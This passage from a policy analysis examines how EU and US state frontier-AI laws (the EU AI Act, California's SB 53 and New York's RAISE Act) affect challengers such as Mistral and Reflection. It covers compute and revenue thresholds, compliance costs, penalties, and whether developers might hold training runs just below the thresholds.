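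Even if Mistral's current models are below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, a serious attempt to catch up would take its next models above it. The company borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would reach the EU threshold in eight or nine days and the American one in twelve weeks.

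It is unclear how serious that attempt will be. Mistral says the new money will significantly expand its frontier research. The blog post *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* (2026) argues that most of it will go into infrastructure, and that three billion is enough for Mistral to exist but not to lead. That fits Mistral's business, which is selling control over data and hardware more than the most capable model. Mistral still counts as a challenger because it can win customers from American laboratories, though mainly businesses that care about control.

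If Mistral tried to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, one factor would be how far its model's compute exceeded the threshold. According to the European Commission, the duties would continue while it considered the arguments, and safety measures don't count as a reason to leave the class. It would also be somewhat awkward for Mistral to tell a regulator that its model is nowhere near the frontier after raising €3 billion to make open-weight AI "the technology frontier".

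### Firms that modify someone else's model

A startup that can't afford to train a large model can download one and train it further. Reflection has made this easier with Beam by releasing code templates for fine-tuning. Deutscher suggests a coding startup could use them to make the model better at programming. Such a firm can compete with the leaders' products without paying for the original training. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) names Cursor (a coding tool), Harvey (legal work) and Character.AI (chatbot companions) as companies that could build near-frontier products this way.

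The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

*When a modifier becomes a provider, with costs at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices*

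| Original model | What the modifier knows | Compute it can add first | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model, trained with 6 × 10^25 | The compute figure | 2 × 10^25 | $14 million |
| The same model | Only that it is in the systemic-risk class | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| Smaller model, trained with 9 × 10^23 | The compute figure | 3 × 10^23 | $210,000 |
| The same smaller model | Only that it is not in the systemic-risk class | 3.3 × 10^22 | $23,000 |

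A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore reduce the allowance for firms that modify its model. In the first two rows, the allowance is a sixth of what it would be if the developer had published the figure.

Most modifiers will not come close to these limits. In a 2025 draft reported on by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to bring a firm into the systemic-risk class. According to the final guidelines, few modifications would meet the one-third test at the time, but the number may grow. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models.

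The consequences of crossing the limit depend heavily on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If it was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be a systemic-risk model too, and the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The rule thus exempts a firm that lightly adapts a strong model but covers one that spends $14 million training it further. The second firm is much more likely to threaten the leaders, though it can also better afford legal help.

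### California's unclear rule for modifiers

SB 53 has no one-third rule, and readers disagree about whether it covers modifiers at all. The dispute comes from the clause on what computing counts toward the 10^26 threshold. The total "shall include computing for the original training run", along with any fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

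Suppose a startup downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. Under a threshold of 10^26, the startup has made a frontier model if the original developer's training counts. If only its own computing counts, it has used a thousandth of the threshold.

Chilson reads the law the second way. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. He takes this to cover only that person, so the law would place no obligations on firms that fine-tune another developer's model. A commenter on the Out of Control post asked where the bill says so, quoted the clause about the original training run, and wondered why that compute would not also count for a fine-tuner. Curl, writing after the bill became law, concluded that the statute "seems to say yes" to counting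 the original training.

Chilson's reading seems somewhat better. The words he relies on are in the definition of who owes the duties, and the clause about the original run makes sense if it refers to a developer's own earlier model. SB 1047 had a test for modifiers, so California's lawmakers also knew how to write one. But "a preceding foundation model" doesn't have to mean the developer's own, so a cautious company would need legal advice before relying on this reading. New York and Illinois have adopted California's definitions, so they will have the same problem from January.

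A startup that modifies an existing model has only the light duties if its revenue is below $500 million, even if the original training counts toward its compute total. A larger company could face the heavier duties. Curl's example is Airbnb, the home-rental company, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the total training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, Airbnb might technically have the same duties as Google.

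The dispute has no practical effect until someone builds on an open model trained with close to or more than 10^26 operations. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside estimates put only a few models above the threshold, and that DeepSeek's latest were not among them. The next generation of open models could quickly change this. Curl adds that Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check whether Qwen exceeds the threshold.

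Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. It would also cover Cursor and Harvey if regulators counted fine-tuning as AI development, so whether the change helped challengers would depend on the details of the definition. He suggests that California's Department of Technology make the change, but under the final law the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

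### Large companies from other industries

Chilson also objects that the $500 million test counts revenue that has nothing to do with AI. He cites an estimate from the NAICS Association, a business data company, that about 9,100 US companies had sales above that level in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Any of them would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. He argues that this discourages them from building their own models and pushes them toward licensing one.

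If he is right, the revenue test helps incumbents, because a bank that gives up on building its own model becomes a customer of a company that already has one.

But hardly any of the 9,100 companies that meet the revenue condition also meet the compute condition. At 2024 prices, a 10^26 training run would cost a company with $500 million in sales 14% of its annual revenue, not counting researchers' pay. Chilson concedes that these companies "will almost certainly license" models whether or not SB 53 exists, because building one is so expensive and difficult. The law could change the decision only for a company that was willing to spend that much and was close to undecided about building its own model.

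A few companies from outside the AI industry build large models. Forlini lists Nvidia, which makes chips, and Xiaomi, best known for phones, among the developers of the most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to different models. These companies are among the strongest potential challengers, and they are also the best able to pay for compliance. A company-wide revenue test puts them in the top tier if they use more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

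Counting only AI revenue would create a different problem. Google and Meta build AI into products they sell or fund with advertising, so they could argue that little of their revenue comes from AI, while a startup that sells only AI would have to count all of its revenue. A test based on AI research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would avoid this problem and also leave out a retailer with a small AI team.

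Chilson's objection is much stronger if California counts the original developer's training toward the total for a company that customizes the model. Hardly any of the 9,100 companies will train a frontier model from scratch, but he expects customizing someone else's to become common. If doing so made each of them a large frontier developer, the law would cover many ordinary businesses, and a company could avoid it by buying a finished service from OpenAI or Google instead. So anyone citing the 9,100 figure needs to settle first whether the original training counts.

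### Open-weight developers abroad

The strongest challengers in open models, measured by usage, are mostly Chinese. Forlini reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent rank ahead of every American developer among open models on OpenRouter. Nvidia has the highest-ranked US model, sixth overall, and OpenAI's open model is nineteenth. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to switch models, so these rankings overstate how much business the Chinese developers have taken from the leaders. They still show that developers often pick Chinese models when they can choose freely.

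Both EU and American state laws can apply to these companies, and the EU requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in Europe before it places a model on the market. But a Chinese laboratory that trains efficiently can stay below the American threshold no matter how popular its models are.

Enforcement is also difficult. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. A penalty of that size would do little to deter a company as large as Alibaba, and it would be hard to collect from a laboratory with no staff or property in the United States.

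The EU has stronger tools. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers give providers with European customers a reason to comply. But once a developer has released a model's weights, neither the developer nor the Commission can recall the copies people already have.

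A foreign developer can also pass its duties on to European firms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU may clearly exclude the European market when it releases a model. If another firm then builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, that firm counts as the model's provider. A startup in Lyon could therefore be responsible for a systemic-risk model it had not trained or changed, without access to the training records. The startup would be safer using a model from a developer that has accepted the EU's rules, which might well be one of the large American laboratories.

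Weak enforcement against foreign developers gives them an advantage over domestic challengers as well as incumbents. Reflection and Mistral compete with Chinese open models more directly than OpenAI does, and the EU can fine Mistral much more easily than it can fine a lab in Hangzhou.

### Compliance relief beside the other costs of entry

The table compares the invented compliance cost of $5 million a year from the earlier illustration with what challengers spend to enter the market.

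| Cost of entry | Amount | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for one 10^25 run, 2024 prices | $7 million | 71% |
| Computing for one 10^26 run, 2024 prices | $70 million | 7% |
| Mistral's borrowing for chips near Paris | $830 million | 0.6% |
| Reflection's two computing deals | $7.3 billion | 0.07% |

The last two rows compare one year of compliance with spending spread over several years. Five years of compliance at $5 million a year would be 3% of Mistral's spending and about a third of 1% of Reflection's, which is still small. The first two rows overstate the burden because they count only computing costs, though chips have become cheaper since 2024, which would raise compliance as a share of the cost of a single run.

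SB 53's revenue test therefore helps Reflection very little. A company with $7.3 billion in computing contracts will not succeed or fail because of a safety framework. Delay could hurt it more than the expense of complying, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model.

By contrast, a laboratory whose largest training run costs $7 million might be unable to train its next model if it had to spend another $5 million a year. The American compute threshold exempts it completely, which is probably the most valuable relief in any of these laws.

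Chips remain the larger obstacle to reaching the frontier. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) writes that access to large-scale computing is concentrated in a few well-funded firms and is a high barrier for others. To address this, SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, academics and nonprofits, but so far the law only requires a plan, due in January 2027. If California builds the cluster at a useful size, it could help new entrants more than the revenue exemption does, though it would need thousands of chips to support even one model like Beam.

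## Estimate what it costs to cross the line

The $5 million a year in the earlier illustration is invented. Judging an actual law requires estimating its real cost, which starts with listing the tasks a developer takes on when it crosses each line. The costs that matter most for competition are those that stay about the same regardless of the developer's size.

### What changes at each line

California's law has two thresholds. A developer that crosses the compute threshold takes on the lighter duties, of which the basic transparency report is probably the cheapest. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if an incident puts someone in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must tell the employees who manage these risks about their whistleblower rights, and it may not punish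 them for reporting a danger.

Chilson thinks the whistleblower rules could be expensive. In Out of Control, he calls them a "layoff shield", because an employee facing dismissal could file a claim, win a quick court order and keep the job for months. The statute limits this risk somewhat by protecting only employees responsible for critical safety incidents and by requiring a court to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules. A laboratory with fifty staff might have two or three such employees, but one lawsuit could still cost it more than all its other light duties combined.

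The expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report. Goodwin explains that the developer must set up an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief its directors every quarter.

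In the EU, only providers in the systemic-risk class have to manage risks, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). They must secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents include two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

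*What makes each cost grow*

| Duty | Who owes it | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers in California | Number of releases |
| Incident reporting | All frontier developers in California | Mostly fixed, plus the work on each incident |
| Safety framework and yearly review | Large frontier developers | Mostly fixed |
| Risk assessments and summaries | Large frontier developers | Number of releases |
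| Quarterly summaries of internal risks | Large frontier developers | Mostly fixed |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Mostly fixed, plus a little for each member of safety staff |
| Model evaluations | EU systemic-risk providers | Number of models and how capable they are |
| Security | EU systemic-risk providers | Large fixed part, plus the size of the infrastructure |

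Revenue does not appear in the right-hand column. A company with forty times the sales of its rival may release a few more models, but it won't release forty times as many, so even the costs that grow with each release take up a larger share of the smaller company's revenue. Security is probably the largest cost and the hardest to attribute to the law, since any laboratory would want to stop competitors from stealing a model that cost $70 million to train.

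New York's law will add to these costs from January. It shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, which in practice means having someone available at weekends. It also creates an enforcement office funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A flat fee would be one more fixed cost, while a fee based on revenue would be easier on smaller developers. Because all three states use the same $500 million threshold, a company that passes it will soon owe full duties in all of them at once. It can reuse most of its paperwork across the states, but not for Illinois's yearly audits.

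### Maximum penalties

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. They face up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow their own framework. Smaller developers also have duties but face no civil penalty under that clause, although their employees can sue over retaliation. The maximum was $10 million until lawmakers cut it in the bill's last weeks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

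The EU sets no lower penalty for small providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

*Maximum penalties for a developer above the compute threshold (revenue in dollars for California, euros for the EU)*

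| Annual revenue | SB 53, per violation | Share of revenue | EU AI Act | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | None | 0% | €15 million | 75% |
| Just over 500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | €15 million | 3% |
| 20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | €600 million | 3% |

These fines are maximums, and a regulator can ask for much less, but they still affect what a cautious company spends on lawyers. A European startup with €20 million in sales has good reason to pay for advice when a mistake could cost it three quarters of a year's revenue. In California, where the maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, a large company would be overspending if it paid several million a year purely to avoid the fine. It would more likely spend that much to protect its reputation.

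The EU's timetable slightly favours companies that were already in the market. Its rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models but not until 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A new entrant's first model doesn't get the extra year. The extra year matters little in practice, because few customers still want a model from mid-2025.

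New York considered much heavier penalties. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. An earlier draft tied the fine to the model's computing cost, starting at 5% and rising to 15%. This is fairer to challengers than a fixed sum because a developer with a cheaper model risks a smaller fine.

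### Published cost estimates

The evidence on compliance costs is limited. None of the estimates below comes from the accounts of a company that has complied with one of these laws, and the most detailed estimate is for a draft that never became law.

That estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules. It priced the European Parliament's version of the duties for general-purpose models, which was the strictest under negotiation in December 2023. It assumed that internal testing would require five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in training compute. It based the cost of outside testing on interviews and on comparable industries such as medical devices. It used a flat €360,000 for paperwork, a figure drawn from the European Commission's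 earlier impact assessment.

*The Future Society's estimates per model, in euros*

| | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | 363,000 | 483,000 | 644,000 |
| Outside testing | 101,000 | 138,000 | 410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Total | 824,000 | 981,000 | 1,414,000 |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

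The Future Society called these costs negligible. In its figures, training compute grows a hundredfold from the first column to the last and investment grows about 33-fold, but the compliance bill less than doubles. Compliance therefore costs the developer of the smallest model about nineteen times as much, as a share of investment, as it costs the developer of the largest.

The shares look small partly because the memo assumes that a developer buys its own chips. It puts the total investment in a 10^25 model at €234 million, while Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough computing for one would cost $7 million. Compliance would add about 15% to that rent. A startup also has to pay researchers, so the true share of its spending is lower. If its wage bill were the €41 million that the memo assumes, compliance would be around 2% of its spending.

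The five extra staff come on top of the safety testing teams that, according to The Future Society, all the affected companies already had. The estimate is therefore an incumbent's added cost, and a newcomer with no testing team would have to pay for one as well.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is a critic of New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several leading AI chatbots to read a draft of the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even at $400 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $1.1 million. These figures are guesses rather than measurements, and that draft still required regular outside audits. But Rinehart had no reason to look for a low number,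 and the result was still roughly one full-time employee.

A US government estimate is lower still. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this would be 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups replied that the figure was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, though the rule was unlikely to apply to her firm.

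Rinehart also warns that official estimates can be wrong. A 2018 federal audit found that agencies had underestimated one paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and overestimated another by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, there is no simple way to correct for them.

The California Senate's floor analysis of SB 53 (2025) puts the cost of enforcing the law at about $2 million a year, for eight staff at the state's Department of Justice. It gives no figure for developers' costs. A figure that circulates in Europe, about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, comes from Germany's statistical office. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, which fall under a separate part of the EU Act.

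Opponents have been no more precise about costs. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, from the American Innovators Network, an industry group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, warns that smaller companies are "least equipped to absorb" the burden of the RAISE Act but does not estimate its cost.

These sources suggest a cost of between a few hundred thousand dollars and about $1.5 million for one model a year. A company with more models would pay more. At The Future Society's prices, four models of 10^26 operations in one year would cost about €4.6 million, assuming the developer sets up its documentation system only once. The invented $5 million is therefore a reasonable high estimate for testing and paperwork, but it leaves out extra security, lawsuits and any sales lost to a delayed release. A single delay could easily cost more than everything else combined.

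### How much the leading laboratories already did

A law adds cost only where it makes a company do something new. Large AI laboratories were already doing much of what SB 53 requires when it passed. In the statute's findings, the legislature described published safety frameworks as an established practice among major developers. The bill's sponsors argued that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

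Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework had grown out of its existing practices. It had published a voluntary safety policy since 2023 and released detailed reports, known as system cards, with its new models. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and so had an interest in making compliance sound easy, but anyone can check that the earlier documents exist. The law also lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card, so a company that already publishes system cards may only have to add a few lines.

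A newcomer doesn't have this head start. Suppose full compliance takes $5 million of work a year and an established laboratory was already doing 80% of it. The law then adds $1 million to the established laboratory's annual costs and $5 million to the newcomer's. If the established laboratory has $20 billion in revenue and the newcomer has just over $500 million, the added cost is 0.005% of revenue for the established laboratory and about 1% for the newcomer, a share about 200 times as large. The 80% is a guess, but any head start widens the gap.

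On the other hand, the established laboratory paid for those practices itself, and the law now stops it from quietly dropping them to save money. The newcomer can also learn from its rivals for free, because SB 53 makes them publish their frameworks. Writing a framework with several examples at hand is much cheaper than writing one from scratch, although the newcomer still has to hire people to carry it out.

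California also lets developers determine much of the cost. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own ways of managing risk. A newcomer could write a modest framework and follow it. A more ambitious framework costs more and carries more legal risk, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own promises. Anthropic has kept its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework and describes the policy as a statement of best practice that may go beyond what the law requires.

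The EU code is more demanding. CSET judges that its safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". If so, the leading laboratories have substantial new work to do, and their existing practices cover a smaller share of the total. That narrows the gap in added cost between them and a newcomer, but only by raising costs for both.

### The cliff in numbers

If a company with just under $500 million in revenue has already trained a model above 10^26 operations, selling slightly more means taking on SB 53's full duties the following year. How much more does it have to sell before crossing the line is worthwhile?

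If crossing the threshold adds a yearly cost *F*, and the profit margin on extra sales is *m*, then another *x* dollars in sales brings in *m* × *x* in profit. The company is as well off as before when that profit equals *F*, so *x* = *F*/*m*. With *F* at $5 million and *m* at 20%, the company needs another $25 million in sales, which is 5% of the $500 million threshold. A company with $510 million in revenue is therefore worse off than one that stopped at $499 million, while a company with $530 million is better off.

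How much this matters depends on how quickly the company passes through that range.

| Added yearly cost | Extra revenue needed at a 20% margin | Share of the $500 million threshold | Time if revenue triples every year | Time if revenue grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2.5 million | 0.5% | Under 2 days | 19 days |
| $5 million | $25 million | 5% | 16 days | 6 months |
| $50 million | $250 million | 50% | 4.5 months | 4 years 3 months |

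The published estimates suggest that SB 53's cost falls in the first two rows. A jump in cost of that size would barely affect a fast-growing laboratory. The bottom row is closer to the cost of a law that required very expensive security or held back releases, which would give a slow-growing company a serious reason to stay small.

The thinner a company's margin, the more extra sales it needs to recover the cost of compliance. At a 5% margin, recovering $5 million takes $100 million in extra sales. The company that triples every year would add that in two months, while the one growing at 10% would need almost two years. The formula still applies to a laboratory that loses money overall, as long as each extra sale brings in more than it costs to serve. If every extra sale loses money, growth can't cover the compliance cost, so the laboratory's investors have to.

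A company that crosses the line is still at a disadvantage to the incumbents. In the earlier illustration, a company with just over $500 million in revenue bears 40 times the burden of an incumbent with $20 billion, measured as a share of sales. That ratio is $20 billion divided by $500 million, so it stays the same whatever the law costs. The exemption has moved the disadvantage from companies with almost no sales to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

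Raising the revenue threshold does help, because it lowers the maximum share of revenue that compliance can take. For a company with full duties, that maximum is *F* divided by the threshold, or 1% in this example. At the $100 million threshold in SB 53's July amendments, it would have been 5%. The EU has no revenue threshold, so it has no such limit. A startup with €2 million in sales and one model just above 10^25 operations would spend almost half its revenue on compliance, based on The Future Society's cost figures.

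*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the usual argument that expensive duties should fall on a few developers because they have the resources to absorb the cost. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) The paper's argument is convincing for a company with $20 billion in revenue. It is still plausible for one with $500 million, since a cost of 1% of revenue rarely ruins a company.

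A compute threshold also creates a sudden jump in costs, which a developer has to consider when planning a training run. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the last tenth of a 10^26 run costs $7 million. For a company that already has over $500 million in revenue, crossing the threshold adds $5 million a year. In Europe, the last tenth of a 10^25 run costs $700,000, and the duties that come with crossing the threshold cost about €1 million. Those duties more than double the cost of the last tenth, so the developer needs a good reason to complete it.

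### Whether the cliff thins out challengers

Chilson argues that thresholds distort how companies grow. He cites France, where many firms stay just below fifty employees to avoid the duties that start at that size, and warns that such cliffs can "thin out the pipeline of challengers" to the largest incumbents. Incumbents lose a rival just as it becomes a threat if the company holds back its growth, sells itself before reaching the threshold, or never finds investors because they expect it to get stuck.

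The cliff calculation resolves much of this. A French firm with 49 workers may grow by only one or two people a year, so it can stay below the 50-worker threshold for a long time. A successful AI laboratory grows much faster, and no sensible investor would ask a company that triples its sales every year to hold them at $499 million to save $5 million.

SB 53's use of the previous year's revenue softens the cliff further. Take a laboratory with $200 million in revenue in 2026 that triples to $600 million in 2027. Its full duties start in January 2028, and if it triples again that year, its revenue reaches $1.8 billion. Its first bill of $5 million is then 0.28% of sales. A company that goes from $470 million to $517 million over the same period and keeps growing at 10% pays 0.88%. The delay helps most where growth is fastest, which is also where the cliff mattered least. (A slower company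 might gain a year by moving a December contract into January.)

Tiered duties are a weaker reply. A laboratory that reaches $500 million in revenue has already set up incident reporting and published basic transparency reports, but those are the cheap parts of compliance. The framework, the risk assessments and the penalties all begin at the revenue threshold. The two tiers mainly help companies like Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which Transformer cites as an example of a developer thought to be doing large training runs without revenue.

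Chilson also objects that thresholds favour large buyers that can pass regulated work to exempt suppliers. A bank could pay a small laboratory to train a model using more than 10^26 operations instead of training it in-house, and the laboratory would owe only the light duties. This would weaken the law's safety purpose but help the challenger by giving it a customer. The arrangement also has a limit, because the bank's payments count as the laboratory's revenue and bring it closer to the $500 million threshold.

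Chilson's objection remains strongest for a company with around $500 million in revenue, slow growth, thin margins and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few companies fit that description today, but cheaper computing or a law with heavier duties could produce more. He accepts that SB 53 is less burdensome than SB 1047, which, according to Goodwin, would also have required safety testing, audits and a way to shut models down. He also sees a practical case for the exemption, since it arguably keeps the law from protecting incumbents and could encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs.

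### What happens when a large company buys an exempt startup

Under SB 53's affiliate rule, a small laboratory with a model above 10^26 operations takes on the full duties if a company with $20 billion in revenue buys it. The laboratory probably also loses the delay that comes from using the previous year's revenue, because the test is based on the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, when the buyer was already earning $20 billion.

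In principle, this makes the startup worth less to a large buyer than to a small one, though the difference is modest. Suppose the startup would have stayed below $500 million in revenue for three more years, and full compliance costs $5 million a year. Selling to a large buyer would then add $15 million in costs. For a company valued at $25 billion, as Reflection is, that is 0.06% of the price, and the lawyers' fees could easily be larger. For a struggling laboratory worth $100 million, it would be 15%, enough to affect the negotiations.

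The cost also depends on the buyer. A retailer with no frontier models would have to build a compliance programme from scratch. Google or OpenAI would already have a framework, a testing team and a reporting channel, and could extend them to the startup's models for far less than $5 million a year. The affiliate rule therefore gives incumbents a small advantage over other large bidders in buying challengers, even though it is meant to stop large companies from using small subsidiaries to avoid regulation.

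A startup has a stronger incentive to merge once its revenue passes $500 million. Two companies with $600 million each pay for separate compliance programmes, but if they merge they can share one, as with any fixed cost. Companies below the threshold are exempt, so they have no such cost to save by merging. If a programme costs $5 million a year, the saving would rarely decide whether two companies merged. At $50 million it might, and some challengers would then be absorbed into larger firms.

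In the EU, a change of owner doesn't affect a model's class, because the test ignores revenue, but it can increase the maximum fine. The law firm Freshfields reads the 3% limit as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group (*EU AI Act unpacked 11*). On that reading, a startup with €20 million in sales faces a maximum of €15 million while it is independent, and €600 million once it belongs to a group with €20 billion. A buyer would want to examine the startup's compliance records before signing, and a startup with poor records might have to accept a lower price.

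## Look for training held just below the line

A developer whose next model would finish slightly above a compute threshold can take on the new duties or train the model a little less. If many developers choose to train less, the duties probably cost more than the published estimates.

### What avoidance would look like

Economists who study tax thresholds plot how many firms report each level of income. If a threshold has no effect, the plot runs smoothly past it. If firms are avoiding the threshold, they bunch just below it and leave a gap just above. The same plot for AI would count models by training compute, with thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

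An empty range just above the threshold is better evidence that developers are holding training below it than a cluster of models just under it. Developers and lawmakers both like round numbers, so a few models reported at "about 10^25" could appear near the threshold even without a law. Rounding wouldn't explain an empty range just above it. The cluster might also sit some way below the threshold, because the state laws count later fine-tuning and a developer that plans to keep improving a model has to leave room for it.

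A law can't have caused bunching that began before anyone proposed it, but that check is hard to apply at 10^26. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and SB 1047 used the same figure in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it before that, as Harned describes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note. Developers therefore knew the number before any of them had officially reported a model that large, so there is no earlier set of large models to compare with today's.

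Comparing developers at the same point in time works better. SB 53's expensive duties apply only to companies above its revenue threshold. If those duties cause bunching, it should appear mainly among companies above that revenue threshold that have not yet trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that already has such a model owes most of the duties anyway, so keeping its next model below 10^26 saves it much less.

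Even a clear cluster of training runs just below the threshold, with a gap above it, would need checking against other explanations. For example, several developers might have bought similar numbers of chips at about the same time and ended up with training runs of similar size.

### What a developer gives up by stopping short

A scaling law gives a rough idea of how tempting it is to stop training early. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the one used here in 2022 and tested it with a model called Chinchilla. It is only a historical illustration, because training methods have improved a great deal since then.

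Their formula for a model's loss is *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *A* and *B* are constants fitted to experiments. *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

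Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. If it chooses the best mix, the reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.15. (The exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154 before rounding.)

Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but stops at 10^26. The model's reducible loss is about 1.5% higher as a result (a factor of 1.1^0.154). If the developer had planned 3 × 10^26 operations, stopping at 10^26 would raise the reducible loss by about 18%.

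Comparing this sacrifice with the cost of compliance requires two more assumptions. The first is that a model's value to its developer rises in proportion to the fall in reducible loss. The second is that the developer had planned a training run of the most profitable size, so the last dollar spent on computing would have added exactly a dollar of value. If the planned run was *r* times the threshold and its computing would have cost *P*, stopping at the threshold loses the developer *P* × (*r*^0.154 − 1)/0.154 in value and saves it *P* × (1 − 1/*r*) in computing costs.

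*Historical illustration: stopping at 10^26 operations, using the Chinchilla law and Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices*

| Planned run | Rise in reducible loss | Value lost | Computing saved | Net sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.5% | $7.4 million | $7 million | $0.4 million |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.8% | $15.5 million | $14 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 6.4% | $44 million | $35 million | $9 million |
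| 2 × 10^26 | 11% | $102 million | $70 million | $32 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | 18% | $251 million | $140 million | $111 million |

The sacrifice is tiny in the first row because the training that the developer drops was worth little more than it cost, but it then grows quickly. If avoiding the duties saves $5 million, stopping at the threshold is profitable only for runs planned at up to about 1.4 × 10^26. If it saves $50 million, that limit rises to about 2.3 × 10^26. For the EU, with a threshold of 10^25 and duties costing about €1 million per model, the limit is a little above 1.5 × 10^25. If developers are avoiding the thresholds, the gap should appear between each threshold and its limit.

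SB 53 makes avoidance less attractive than the table suggests, because its most expensive duties apply to the company as a whole. A company can avoid them only by keeping every model below 10^26. A company that had planned three models at 1.3 × 10^26 each would give up about $10 million to save $5 million a year.

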